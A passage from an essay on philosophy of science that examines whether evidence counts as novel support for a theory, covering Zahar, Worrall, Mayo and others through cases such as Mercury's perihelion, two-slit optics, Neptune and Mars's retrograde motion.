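The trip along the line of motion should take longer by about one part in 200 million, because the earth circles the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. Michelson and Morley could hope to detect this difference because the two beams form a pattern of light and dark bands when they meet again, and the pattern moves if one beam falls behind the other. In 1887 they used mirrors to stretch the effective length of each arm to about 11 metres. They expected the pattern to move by about 0.4 of the width of a band as they turned the instrument, but they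 saw less than a twentieth of that.

Lorentz's contraction removes the difference exactly. If the arm lying along the motion shrinks to L√(1 − v²/c²), substituting this length into the first formula gives the second. An 11-metre arm would shrink by only about 55 billionths of a metre, a tenth of the wavelength of visible light.

Popper thought the contraction hypothesis was untestable, which is ad hoc₁ in Zahar's terms. He withdrew this claim after Grünbaum pointed to the Kennedy-Thorndike experiment, but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's theory and therefore more ad hoc. Lakatos thought Popper had raised the wrong objection. He held that the contraction, which the physicist George FitzGerald had proposed independently, was ad hoc₂ because it was perfectly testable and soon failed its tests.

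Zahar also wanted to show that Lorentz's theories were not ad hoc₃. His best evidence was that Lorentz had given the contraction a cause. Lorentz suggested that the forces holding a solid together might pass through the ether, just as electric forces do. Motion through the ether would then alter those forces, and the solid would settle into a slightly shorter shape. One would expect this reasoning in a programme that explained things by means of the ether. Zahar concluded that none of Lorentz's successive theories was ad hoc in any of the three senses.

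Einstein's 1905 theory, special relativity, gives the same result from two principles. The laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and light in empty space travels at c however its source moves. For an observer standing beside the instrument, the arms are equal and light travels at c along both, so each round trip takes 2L/c and the pattern should not move. An observer who saw the instrument fly past would measure one arm as shorter, by exactly Lorentz's factor, and would also expect no movement. In this theory, the shortening comes from the way moving observers measure lengths and times, not from a force squeezing the arm.

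The two theories make the same predictions, so Zahar based his preference for Einstein's on its heuristic, the guidance it gave for further research. Einstein's followers could require every law to keep the same form for all observers in uniform motion, a property called Lorentz invariance, and could rewrite any law that did not. Zahar's favourite example was Max Planck's 1906 revision of Newton's second law. On Zahar's account, the same heuristic eventually led Einstein to general relativity, whose explanation of Mercury's orbit in 1915 gave his programme an empirical success that Lorentz's could not match. Until then, it had been reasonable for Lorentz to continue with his own programme.

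Zahar's definition of novelty has an awkward consequence for the Michelson-Morley experiment. The result was not novel for Lorentz's contraction hypothesis, because Lorentz wanted to explain that result. Textbooks used to say that Einstein did too, but Gerald Holton argued in 1969 that the experiment had played little part in Einstein's thinking. If Holton was right, the result was novel for Einstein's theory but not for Lorentz's, although both theories imply it equally well.

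It is uncertain whether Michelson's result lay outside the problem Einstein was trying to solve. Near the beginning of his 1905 paper, Einstein mentioned unsuccessful attempts to detect the earth's motion through the ether, without naming Michelson. Such failures were therefore part of his problem, whether or not he had Michelson's in mind. Zahar's definition leaves open whether a problem situation contains particular experiments or general kinds of result, and the answer depends on which it contains.

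### What historians made of Zahar's account

In 1974 the journal that had published Zahar's paper printed more than fifty pages of replies. Arthur Miller and Kenneth Schaffner corrected many of his historical claims, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend complained that Zahar never said what the hard core of Einstein's programme was. The historian Michel Janssen, in *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies*, accepts most of these corrections but doesn't think they undermine Zahar's account of Lorentz. He thinks Lorentz's work from 1892 to 1916 could quite naturally be described as a progressive programme, but he disputes that Einstein had a rival one.

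As Janssen sees it, Lorentz and Einstein shared one set of equations but disagreed about what Lorentz invariance meant. Lorentz took it to be a property that all the laws happened to share, while Einstein took it to reflect the structure of space and time. Einstein didn't have the better heuristic either, because Lorentz had already been using the invariance to get results. In 1895 Lorentz derived the formula for how much moving water drags light along with it, which Max von Laue derived from Einstein's theory only in 1907. By 1899 Lorentz also had a mathematical equivalent of Planck's revision of Newton's law.

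Zahar also had to assume, as he knew, that special and general relativity were stages of a single programme. The assumption looked harmless in 1973, but historians have since traced Einstein's path between the two theories in detail and found so many changes of direction that Janssen doubts any core or heuristic lasted throughout.

Janssen's most damaging objection is that Zahar's account makes Lorentz irrational. On that account, it became irrational to hold on to the ether in November 1915, when Einstein explained Mercury's orbit. Lorentz knew of this success and still believed in the ether for the rest of his life. (Zahar had him converting to relativity around 1914, which Janssen says the texts rule out.) A follower of Lakatos can call Lorentz stubborn, but such a reconstruction was meant to show the good sense in what scientists actually did.

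Lorentz doesn't look especially stubborn, either. Mercury's orbit is a fact about gravitation, and it is hard to see how it could settle whether a moving arm shrinks because of forces in the ether or because of the nature of space and time. In *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, Janssen sides with Einstein for a reason that involves no novel facts. Lorentz had to assume that the laws of matter and the laws of electromagnetic fields have the same invariance, which was a coincidence in his theory, whereas in Einstein's it follows from the structure of space and time.

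None of this refutes Zahar's definition of novelty, which does not depend on his account of Lorentz. But it means that the case he built the definition for gives it little support, so the argument for the definition relies more on the case of Mercury.

### Did Einstein set out to explain Mercury's orbit?

Zahar held that Mercury's orbit supports general relativity because Einstein had not been trying to explain it. In Carrier's paraphrase, the explanation came as "an unexpected present".

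Einstein had in fact been hoping for this result for eight years. On 24 December 1907 he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he was working on a relativistic treatment of gravitation, with which he hoped to explain "the still unexplained secular changes in the perihelion of Mercury" ("secular" here means slow and cumulative).

After that he seemed to drop the subject. *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury* reports that neither his publications nor his surviving letters mention the anomaly again until late 1915. But in the late 1980s, the project that publishes the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein obtained a copy of about fifty pages of calculations from the family of his friend Michele Besso. Most of them date from June 1913. They apply the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory to Mercury. This was an early version of general relativity that Einstein had just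 worked out with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

According to Janssen and Renn's *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021), Einstein found an approximate solution for the sun's gravitational field. Besso then derived an equation for the angle through which a planet travels as its distance from the sun changes, and Einstein used it to calculate the angle between the planet's nearest and farthest points from the sun. This angle is exactly 180 degrees if the ellipse is fixed, and any excess is the angle the perihelion moves in half an orbit.

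Einstein's first answer for the advance of Mercury's perihelion was 1,821 arcseconds per century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets together. He wrote "independently checked" next to it. But he and Michele Besso had used a figure for the sun's mass that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, the answer was a hundred times too large. Both men found the mistake. The correct result was about 18 arcseconds, less than half of what they needed. They looked for the rest in other effects, such as the sun's rotation, but that effect was much too small and worked in the wrong direction.

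Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and held on to the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn call this perfectly rational, arguing that the theory would have been refuted if the correct result had been 1,800 arcseconds, whereas 18 was only disappointing. In December 1914 Johannes Droste, a student of Lorentz, published the same figure.

On 18 November 1915 Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new equations gave 43 arcseconds per century for the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion. The mathematician David Hilbert, who was working on the same problem, congratulated him the next day and marvelled at how fast he could calculate. Hilbert did not know that Einstein had already worked through a similar calculation in 1913. The *Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* points out that the two methods were virtually identical.

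Ten days later Einstein gave the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld three reasons for giving up the draft theory, in a letter published as *To Arnold Sommerfeld* in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein. Its equations failed for a uniformly rotating system. They gave Mercury 18 arcseconds instead of the 45, give or take 5, observed at the time. He had also found that an argument he thought singled out those equations allowed any number of others.

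Einstein hoped to explain the anomaly in 1907, tried to in 1913, and in 1915 cited it against the theory that had failed to explain it. The anomaly seems clearly to have been part of his problem situation. By Zahar's own definition, Mercury's orbit was therefore not novel for general relativity and should not support the theory. Zahar could not have known about the manuscript in 1973, though the letter to Sommerfeld had been in print since 1968.

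He could still argue that Mercury did not *govern* the construction of the theory. Einstein's main aim was to extend the principle of relativity from uniform motion to all motion, and he tolerated the wrong answer for Mercury while he thought he was making progress toward that aim. In 1952 he told the physicist Max Born that the equations would be convincing even if Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight and the reddening of light by gravity had all contradicted them, because they did away with the privileged reference frames of earlier physics.

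This defence has some merit, but it requires ranking Einstein's aims, and the evidence for the ranking is thin. The remark to Born came 37 years after the event. The manuscript survives only because it ended up with Besso; Janssen and Renn think Einstein would almost certainly have thrown it away. The difficulty is worse in other cases. Carrier lists historians who trace Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory of burning to the fizzing of gases out of solids, the weight that metals gain when heated, the composition of acids or the disappearance of strongly heated diamonds. Under Zahar's definition, each of these histories gives the theory a different set of supporting facts.

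### Gardner's two criteria

Most physicists who think that Mercury's orbit supports general relativity would not change their minds on reading the letter to Habicht. What impresses them is that Einstein had no way to adjust his answer. In general relativity the perihelion of an orbit advances on each circuit by an angle, in radians, of

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how elongated the ellipse is. Astronomers and physicists had measured all of these, and the speed of light, without using the anomaly. With Mercury's values the formula gives about 0.104 arcseconds per circuit. Mercury completes about 415 circuits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds.

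Colin Howson described a contrasting case in 1984. A Newtonian supposes that the sun is slightly flattened, which would also make Mercury's perihelion advance, and then chooses the amount of flattening that gives the right figure. Unlike Einstein, the Newtonian has used the 43 arcseconds to build the theory.

Einstein did use Mercury in a weaker way, since the draft theory's failure to match its orbit helped persuade him to drop that theory. Some of the agreement might therefore be due to selection, as with the physicist who guesses twenty equations and keeps the one that fits. But Einstein was not choosing from a long list, and he had other reasons to give up the draft theory. Rejecting a theory that gave 18 arcseconds also did very little to ensure that the next one would give 43.

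Zahar defined novelty by whether a fact was part of the problem, but his Mercury example depends on whether Einstein used the fact. Gardner therefore separated problem-novelty from use-novelty. The manuscript and the letters have since made Mercury a good illustration of the difference, because they show that its orbit was part of the problem situation but that Einstein did not use it to construct the equations that explained it.

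Conversely, a theorist can build a theory using a fact it was not meant to explain, as general relativity again shows. Nobody in 1915 was puzzled by the strength of ordinary gravity, such as the pull that holds the moon in its orbit. Newton's law described it very well, and Einstein was not trying to explain it. But he used it constantly, requiring his equations to agree with Newton's law wherever gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. Einstein told Sommerfeld that three years earlier he and Grossmann had considered equations very close to the final ones but rejected them because they mistakenly believed the equations failed this requirement. The final equations also contain a constant that fixes how strongly matter produces gravity, and physicists set its value by matching Newton's law.

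If a problem situation contains only the puzzles a theorist wants to solve, the strength of ordinary gravity lay outside Einstein's, so it counts as novel under Zahar's definition. General relativity would then gain support from a number that physicists had put into it, and that it would have matched whatever the number had been. Zahar could avoid this by including in the problem situation everything a theorist relies on, but Mercury's orbit would still be inside it, because Einstein was trying to explain it. On either reading, general relativity loses the support from Mercury's orbit that Zahar introduced his definition to secure. Under use-novelty, Mercury's orbit does support the theory, as Zahar wanted, and the strength of gravity does not.

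## Can a fact used to build a theory also support it?

In the 1970s Worrall held that a fact used to build a theory cannot also support it, which turned use-novelty into a rule about evidence. Mayo (1996), a later critic, quotes his 1978 version in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*: a fact supports a theory if and only if the theory implies it and it was not used to construct the theory. Philosophers often call this the no-double-use rule.

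### The case for the rule

Mayo lists three ways a theorist can use a fact, and examples from earlier sections illustrate them. Howson's Newtonian used Mercury's orbit to choose a value for the flatness of the sun. The defender of nourishing bread used the poisonings to write an exception into the claim. The physicist with twenty equations used the March result to decide which one to keep, without altering any of them.

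Worrall starts with why people take a theory's success as a sign of truth. A theory could give exactly the right figure for something by luck, but that is so improbable that people conclude the theory must be at least partly right. The inference fails if someone adjusted the theory until it gave the right figure, because its success then shows only how adaptable the theory is and how ingenious its supporters are.

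Giere, in *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, reached much the same rule by asking what makes a test good. A good test has a high chance of accepting a hypothesis if it is true and of rejecting it if it is false, unlike a coin flip, which would be right only half the time. Giere's example was Fresnel's wave theory of diffraction, the spreading of light around edges. Physicists already knew the pattern of bands beside the shadow of a straight edge, and according to Giere, Fresnel would not consider any model that gave a different pattern. Any model he proposed was therefore almost certain to get straight edges right, even if it was wrong about diffraction in general. In 1984 Giere wrote that facts built into a hypothesis in this way "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis even if it were wildly mistaken".

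Worrall agreed with the rule but not with the example, since, as Mayo points out, he cited the straight-edge pattern as a fact that Fresnel had not used. If two of the rule's leading defenders could disagree about what Fresnel used, others may also find the rule hard to apply.

### An urn, a class average and a van

A more basic problem is that people often use a fact twice without doing anything wrong. In *Fitting your theory to the facts*, Howson (1990) argued that counterexamples to the rule are easy to invent. One of his, which Worrall retells, involves an urn that contains black and white balls in a fixed but unknown proportion. Without looking inside, someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. Suppose that 620 of 1,000 draws are white. Standard statistical methods then yield an estimate that 62 percent of the balls are white, plus or minus 3 percentage points.

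The sample is both the source of this estimate and the evidence for it. Under the no-double-use rule, 1,000 draws would give no reason to believe the estimate, and only a second sample could support it.

In an even simpler example, Mayo averages the SAT scores (from an American college entrance test) of the students in her logic class and gets 1121. She used the scores to form the hypothesis that the class average is 1121, and they also prove it. She thinks it would be absurd to suppose that further tests could support it better.

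Detectives also break the rule that a fact used to build a theory can't support it. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, investigators found an identification number on a mangled piece of a van's chassis and traced it to the man who had rented the van. The number led them to their suspect and was also good evidence against him. Within a day of the explosion, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility. Their claims also fitted the known facts, but carried little weight because the callers rang after the first news reports and could have learned the facts from them.

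### Certain to fit, but not certain to be wrong

Mayo traces the mistake in the argument for the rule to the words "no matter what". A hypothesis fitted to the data will fit no matter what the data are. Worrall and Giere seem to have concluded that it will fit no matter whether it is true, which is a different claim. If the number on the chassis had been different, the investigators would have traced a different van and suspected someone else. They were certain to find a suspect who fitted the number, but they were unlikely to find the wrong one. By contrast, the callers could have made their claims whether or not they had planted the bomb.

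Mayo makes the same point by comparing two pollsters. An honest pollster finds that 45 percent of a random sample approve of the president, and reports that figure, give or take 3 points. A wishful pollster reports that at least half the country approves, whatever the sample shows. Both are certain to have something to report. But the honest pollster's method gives a false report only about one time in twenty, while the wishful pollster's report is false whenever the president's true approval is below half. Mayo concludes that people should ask how well the evidence rules out the ways a hypothesis could be wrong, and she built a general theory of severe tests on this idea.

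Iseda points out a gap in this argument in *Use-Novelty, Severity and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*. A method that always passes the hypothesis it builds also passes that hypothesis when the hypothesis is false. For example, the one honest poll in twenty that goes wrong still fits its own sample perfectly. In symbols, if P(pass) = 1, then P(pass | false) = 1 as well, unless the hypothesis has no chance of being false. The class average meets this exception, but Iseda considers it a very unusual case.

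Iseda also argued that if the poll passes Mayo's criterion, some plainly rigged hypotheses must pass it too. Suppose someone tosses a coin four times, gets heads, tails, tails, heads, and concludes that heads was certain on the first and fourth tosses and impossible on the other two. If the coin is fair, four tosses would produce this hypothesis only one time in sixteen. The hypothesis therefore seems to have passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false.

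Iseda is right on both points, but Mayo's distinction holds if the question is how often a method produces a false hypothesis. The honest pollster's method does so about 5 percent of the time. The coin-tosser's method does so every time if the coin is fair, because any four tosses lead to some hypothesis of this kind and all of them are false. Mayo (2014) seems to have had this in mind in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, where she denies that she meant a conditional probability and gives 5 percent as the rate at which the pollster's kind of method produces false estimates.

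That rate holds, however, only if the sample is random and the proportion stays the same during the measurement. These assumptions are uncontroversial for urns, but in science the assumptions behind a measurement may include the theory in dispute.

### Worrall's reply

Worrall accepts the counterexamples and no longer defends the rule in its simple form. He thinks they show that a fact can support a theory in two ways, and that his rule was correct about one of them.

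His reply relies on the difference between a core theory, which is the general claim that all versions of a theory share, and a specific version of it. The core usually leaves some values or details open, called free parameters, which scientists can often sensibly fix only by using data. They could guess a value, test it and guess again, but Worrall compares this to looking for a needle in an infinitely large haystack.

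A fact used to fix a free parameter gives conditional support to the resulting version of the theory. It gives anyone who already accepts the theory's core a good, sometimes conclusive, reason to accept that version, but it gives nobody a reason to accept the core itself. Unconditional support extends to the core, and Worrall holds that a fact can provide it only if scientists developed the specific version independently of that fact.

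Some simple probability helps to explain the difference. Let T be the core, T′ the specific version and e the fact used to fix the parameter. T′ includes T, and T together with e implies T′. So once e is known, T′ is true exactly when T is, and

P(T′ | e) = P(T | e)

Suppose a physicist thinks it 60 percent likely that light consists of waves. She then measures the wavelength of a certain kind of light and gets a reading that is equally probable whether or not light consists of waves. Before the measurement, the version of the wave theory with that particular wavelength might have had a probability of 1 percent. Afterwards it has 60 percent, because the measurement has ruled out every other version. The measurement therefore strongly supports that version, but it doesn't support the core claim that light consists of waves, which is still 60 percent likely.

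In the urn example, the core assumption is that the proportion of white balls is fixed. The estimate depends on this assumption, but people overlook that because nobody takes seriously the possibility that a demon is changing the balls between draws. The class average does not depend on any theory, because it follows from the scores by arithmetic. Worrall says that adding up the scores demonstrates the average and doesn't test anything.

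### The wavelength of sodium light

Worrall's main example comes from nineteenth-century optics. A physicist who accepts the wave theory wants to know the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, which the theory does not specify. She shines the light through two narrow slits onto a screen. Waves from the two slits arrive at the centre of the screen in step, which makes a bright band there. Further out, the waves from one slit have a longer journey than the waves from the other. Where the difference is exactly one wavelength, they are in step again and make another bright band. If d is the distance between the slits, D the distance from the slits to the screen and X the distance from the central band to the next bright one, the wavelength is

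λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

Suppose the slits are 0.5 mm apart, the screen is 2 m away and she finds the next bright band at 2.356 mm. The wavelength is then about 589 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).

A wave theory with the wavelength set at 589 nanometres implies that the band will appear at 2.356 mm, but this doesn't support the theory, because the experimenter calculated the wavelength from the band's position. If she had found the band at 2.8 mm, she would have set the wavelength at 700 nanometres, and the theory would have fitted equally well. Wave theorists can use the measurement to choose which version of their theory to adopt, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the wave theory.

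She now replaces the two slits with a single slit 0.1 mm wide. This produces a broad bright band with a dark band on either side. The first dark band appears where light from one edge of the slit travels exactly one wavelength further than light from the other edge. Light from each point in one half of the slit is then half a wavelength out of step with light from the matching point in the other half, so they cancel. If the slit has width a and the dark band is at a distance Y from the centre,

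λ = aY / √(Y² + D²)

With a wavelength of 589 nanometres and the screen still 2 m away, Y should be about 11.8 mm. She did not use this experiment to find the wavelength, and she has no free parameter left to adjust if the prediction fails. If the dark band appeared at 14 mm, the same light would have a wavelength of 589 nanometres in one experiment and 700 in the other, which would count against the wave theory. If it appears at 11.8 mm, the result supports the core.

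Combining the two formulas shows why. At these small angles, √(X² + D²) and √(Y² + D²) are both almost equal to D, so the wavelength cancels out and leaves

Y ≈ (d/a) X = 5X

In this apparatus, the wave theory implies that the second distance is five times the first for light of any single wavelength. She could not have tested this relation with the two slits alone. The single slit supports the core because it tests this relation, which the core implies whatever the wavelength is.

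A colleague could do the experiments in the opposite order, using the single slit to find the wavelength and then predicting the result for two slits. Each physicist has used one measurement to predict the other, so Worrall credits the wave theory with one success in both cases. A rival theory that its supporters had adjusted to fit both measurements would have no successes, while a hypothetical theory that gave both results without using either would have two.

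Worrall also uses this example against Mayo. A theory fitted to the two-slit result is bound to pass that check whether or not light consists of waves, so he thinks her diagnosis does not justify the double use here. Mayo could fairly reply that the method gives an accurate wavelength nearly every time, as long as light is a wave. But that makes the support conditional on the core claim that light is a wave, as Worrall says.

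But Worrall seems to go too far when he says that the two-slit data give no reason to accept the wave theory. Even a physicist with no idea of the wavelength would expect a row of roughly evenly spaced bright and dark bands, because only the distance between them depends on the wavelength. She used that distance to fix the wavelength, but she did not use the existence of the bands, so their existence could support the core of the theory even though it comes from the same experiment. Gerhard Schurz limited Worrall's claim in a way that allows for this. According to the summary of his argument in *Introduction* (Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz 2014), a result cannot support a general theory if the theory could have been made to fit every possible outcome of the experiment. The wave theory could accommodate almost any spacing, but not easily a single smooth patch of light.

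### Gosse's fossils

In 1857 the English naturalist Philip Henry Gosse proposed that God had created the world with signs of a past that never happened. In Worrall's version, God made the world in 4004 BC, more or less as it is now, and included patterns in the rocks that look like the remains of extinct animals. A creationist can use this idea to account for every fossil ever found.

This argument has the same structure as the two-slit measurement. The core is that God created the world in 4004 BC, and the free parameters are the details of what God put in it. When someone finds a fossil, it fixes one of those details, and the resulting version of creationism implies that the fossil is there. Worrall accepts that the fossils give this version very strong conditional support. People who are already certain of the date of creation should conclude that God made the fossils too, but the fossils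 give them no reason to have become creationists in the first place.

Physicists could go on to believe the 589-nanometre version because they had separate evidence that light is a wave. Creationists have no such evidence for their core. Each parameter they fix also helps them predict much less. Knowing the wavelength of sodium light lets physicists predict the results of many other experiments, but the pattern in one rock does not help a creationist predict the pattern in the next.

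By the equation above, Gosse's version ends up only as probable as creationism itself, and the fossils may have made creationism less probable. The theory of evolution leads people to expect extinct species in old rocks, whereas a creator could have put anything there, or nothing. A theory that divides its probability among so many possible results becomes less probable relative to one that made something like the actual result likely.

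Conditional support can also be weaker than Worrall's examples suggest. Immanuel Velikovsky, another of his favourite cases, claimed that a piece of Jupiter had broken off and repeatedly passed close to the earth, causing the disasters of the Old Testament. If so, other cultures that kept written records should have recorded similar disasters. When some had no suitable records, Velikovsky attributed this to collective amnesia. Mayo rejects even the limited claim that a particular culture had forgotten such disasters, because Velikovsky would have diagnosed amnesia whether or not anyone had forgotten anything.

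Mayo's verdict seems right, and it fits Worrall's scheme if we add that a fact gives strong conditional support only when the core and the fact together leave few other options, as they do with sodium light. In Velikovsky's case, the core and the missing records together do not imply amnesia. Even if his comet were real, the records might have been lost, or the disasters might have missed that part of the world.

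Mayo compares Velikovsky with the astronomers who discarded one set of Sobral photographs in 1919. They too explained away an awkward result, and they used the photographs themselves to do it. But unlike Velikovsky, they could check whether their excuse was true. They analysed the images by methods that were well known at the time and found that the mirror had expanded unevenly in the sun's heat.

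### Uranus and Neptune

Worrall describes two ways a core theory can gain unconditional support. One is through independent evidence, as when a single-slit experiment confirms a wavelength obtained from a two-slit experiment. His best-known example is the discovery of Neptune.

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path they had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams in England and Le Verrier in France each assumed that the theory was correct and that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. They used the motion of Uranus to calculate where that planet should be. In 1846 Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, pointed a telescope where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted position.

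If Newton's theory was right, the motion of Uranus supported the existence of a new planet. But that motion did not support Newton's theory itself, because Adams and Le Verrier had chosen the planet's mass and orbit to produce it. The sighting of Neptune through a telescope was a separate fact that they had not used, so it supported both Newton's theory and the planet's existence.

Le Verrier's later belief in Vulcan shows that the distinction matters. He reasoned about Mercury much as he had about Uranus, and the conditional support was good, because if Newton's theory had been exactly right, something like Vulcan would probably have had to exist. But it was not exactly right, and nobody found Vulcan. If fitting an unseen body to a planet's motion had been enough to support the core, the anomaly in Mercury's motion would have supported Newton's theory, which could not explain it.

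A free parameter can be a choice between two possibilities instead of a number. The early wave theory left open whether light waves vibrate along their direction of travel, as sound does, or at right angles to it. Fresnel and Arago found that the bands in a two-slit experiment disappear if the light from one slit is polarised at right angles to the light from the other. This more or less forced wave theorists to conclude that light vibrates at right angles to its path, but it gave people who didn't already accept the wave theory no new reason to do so. The mathematician William Rowan Hamilton then used this version of the theory to predict how light would behave in certain crystals. Humphrey Lloyd confirmed the predictions by experiment, and that result supported the wave theory in general.

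### Why Mars moves backwards

The other way a core can earn unconditional support is when a fact follows from it naturally, without special adjustments. Worrall's example is the motion of Mars, which people had observed for many centuries before Copernicus.

Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars from night to night. About every 780 days, it reverses and moves westward for some weeks before resuming its eastward course. Astronomers call the westward movement retrograde motion.

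In Ptolemy's astronomy the earth stands still. If Mars simply circled the earth at a constant speed, it would always drift eastward, so Ptolemy placed it on an epicycle, a smaller circle whose centre travels around the large one. Mars moves westward on the part of the epicycle nearest the earth. If the epicycle has a suitable size and speed, this outweighs the eastward motion of its centre, and Mars appears to move backwards, which is called retrograde motion. Astronomers chose the size and speed to match what they saw, so retrograde motion supports this version of the theory only for people who already believe that the earth stands still.

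Copernicus had the earth and Mars both travelling around the sun, with the earth on the inside and moving faster. In modern figures, the earth travels at about 30 kilometres per second and Mars at about 24. When the earth passes between Mars and the sun, the two planets are moving in the same direction, some 78 million kilometres apart. The earth pulls ahead by nearly 6 kilometres every second, so Mars appears to slip backwards against the stars by about a third of a degree a day. When Mars is on the far side of the sun, the planets are moving in opposite directions, and Mars appears to go forwards by about 0.7 degrees a day. The retrograde motion results from watching a slower planet from a faster one, much as a car seems to slide backwards when a faster car overtakes it. Copernicus did not need to give Mars an epicycle to produce it. (He did use epicycles to get the exact positions right,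 and Worrall claims only the general effect as a success for the core.)

Worrall writes that this derivation requires only one extra assumption, that the earth moves relatively quickly round its smaller orbit and so periodically laps Mars. Lapping alone is not quite enough. Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the sun, so if its orbit were more than 1.88 times as wide as the earth's, it would travel faster than the earth. The earth would still lap Mars, because Mars would have further to go, but Mars would never appear to move backwards. The actual ratio is about 1.52, and Copernicus had to work it out from observations of Mars.

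The timing of the retrograde motion is a better example. In Copernicus's system, Mars can appear to move backwards only around the time the earth passes it, when Mars is opposite the sun in the sky. This is true whatever the sizes of the orbits. Ptolemy's followers got the same timing by setting the speed of the epicycle so that Mars would be nearest the earth when it was opposite the sun, and they had to do the same for Jupiter and Saturn.

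Worrall credits Ptolemy's theory with an independent success. The theory puts Mars on the near side of its epicycle when the planet moves backwards, so Mars should be at its brightest then, and it is. Nobody designed the epicycle to produce this result. As far as Worrall can tell, no follower of Ptolemy ever noticed it, and it would not have helped them against Copernicus, whose theory also puts Mars closest to the earth at that time.

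### Can "naturally" be made precise?

The core of Copernicus's theory does not by itself imply retrograde motion. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a general theory has no observable consequences without further assumptions, and Worrall shows that this is true even of Copernicus's theory. Suppose that Mars sits on an epicycle that stays still most of the time, but turns whenever the earth overtakes Mars, at exactly the rate needed to keep Mars from seeming to move backwards. Both planets would still go round the sun, but we would never see retrograde motion.

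Worrall calls this assumption monstrous, and few people would disagree. But he does not define "natural". He justifies giving natural consequences so much weight by saying that it would be a miracle if a completely misguided theory had such successes, and he admits that this isn't much of a justification.

We can't tell whether a fact follows naturally from a theory by counting the extra assumptions it needs, because anyone can join ten assumptions with "and" and call the result one assumption.

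Votsis and colleagues report three proposals that depend instead on how well the parts of a theory hold together. Marc Lange holds that support spreads through a theory unless the theory is an arbitrary conjunction, a set of unrelated claims strung together. Ioannis Votsis formally defines a "monstrous" relation between parts, which roughly measures their lack of unity, and argues that support stops spreading where this relation occurs. Samuel Schindler, who rejects Worrall's account, thinks that successful predictions count for more only when they reveal that a theory captures a real coherence among the facts.

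These proposals handle Gosse's case well. A creationist could delete one fossil from the list of things God made without affecting the rest of the list, whereas a physicist who changes the wavelength of sodium light changes the predicted result of every experiment that uses it. But the proposals may not separate Ptolemy from Copernicus. Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars is bound up with the rest of his account of the planet, since it affects where Mars appears, how bright it is and when it turns back, yet astronomers still had to shape it to fit the retrograde motion.

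A more promising test is to vary the free parameters and see whether the fact still follows. The wave theory gives Y ≈ 5X for any wavelength that would produce visible bands in both experiments, but it puts a bright band at 2.356 mm for only one wavelength. In Copernicus's system, Mars can turn back only when it is opposite the sun, whatever the width of its orbit. In Ptolemy's, Mars turns back opposite the sun only if someone has chosen the right speed for the epicycle. The bare fact that Mars moves backwards is an intermediate case, because in Copernicus's system it follows for a wide range of orbits but not all. By this test, naturalness is a matter of degree, and we can judge it without knowing what Copernicus was thinking.

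The test depends on where we draw the line between a theory's core and its free parameters. A follower of Ptolemy could insist that epicycles synchronized with the sun had always been part of the core, and then the timing would follow from his core too. But he would have to justify including that synchronization, and his only reason would be that the planets turn back when they are opposite the sun.

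## Does it matter what a theorist used, or only what the theory needed?

In 1974 Musgrave raised an objection to Zahar's criterion that applies equally to use-novelty. Suppose two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, and only one uses a certain fact along the way. Under either criterion, the fact supports the theory as proposed by the scientist who didn't use it, but not as proposed by the one who did. Musgrave thought it absurd for support to vary from person to person, and Worrall agrees that the same evidence must give the same theory the same support.

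Suppose that in 1915 a second physicist had tried different equations until she found some that gave 43 arcseconds for Mercury, and that these were the same as Einstein's. Her theory and his would have made the same predictions. Under use-novelty, Mercury's orbit would have supported his theory but not hers. A student who found the equations in a textbook would need to know which physicist they came from before she could say whether Mercury's orbit supported them.

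In 1997, Leplin made the more general complaint that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" do not seem to affect the theory's standing in the way that use-novelty requires (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### What led Lavoisier to his theory?

Carrier thinks the difficulty is worse than Musgrave supposed, because Musgrave's objection assumes that historians can at least find out how each scientist reached the theory. Carrier's counterexample is Lavoisier's theory that a burning substance combines with part of the air instead of giving off phlogiston. Lavoisier began a series of experiments on burning in 1772, and historians disagree about why.

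Meldrum pointed to an article Cigna published in May of that year, because Lavoisier's first experiments used the same substances as Cigna's, sulphur and phosphorus. Others pointed to diamonds, which mysteriously disappeared when heated strongly. By the early 1770s some scientists had concluded that the diamonds were burning, which might have made burning seem worth studying more closely.

Guerlac rejected both explanations and argued that Lavoisier started from effervescence, or fizzing, which Lavoisier took to be the escape of air trapped in a substance. Air also escaped when chemists turned a calx, the powder that forms when a metal is strongly heated, back into metal. On Guerlac's account, this led Lavoisier to investigate how calces form and how things burn. Morris thought that Lavoisier was mainly working on a theory of solids, liquids and gases, in which a substance becomes a gas by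 combining with enough "matter of heat". Kohler thought the starting point was the composition of acids, and the traditional account begins with the weight that metals gain when they turn into calces. Hankins listed the possibilities and concluded that we will never know exactly what prompted Lavoisier's work.

If Guerlac is right, Zahar's criterion implies that the gain in weight can support Lavoisier's theory but the gas from a calx cannot, because the gas was part of the problem he was trying to solve. If the traditional account is right, the criterion implies the reverse. Lavoisier's fellow chemists had to decide whether to give up phlogiston without Guerlac's research.

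Judging whether a fact is use-novel requires different historical evidence, which is no easier to find. A fact can prompt a scientist to start work without being used to build the resulting theory. Even if historians proved that the gain in weight had prompted Lavoisier's work, they would still need to find out whether he had shaped his theory to fit it.

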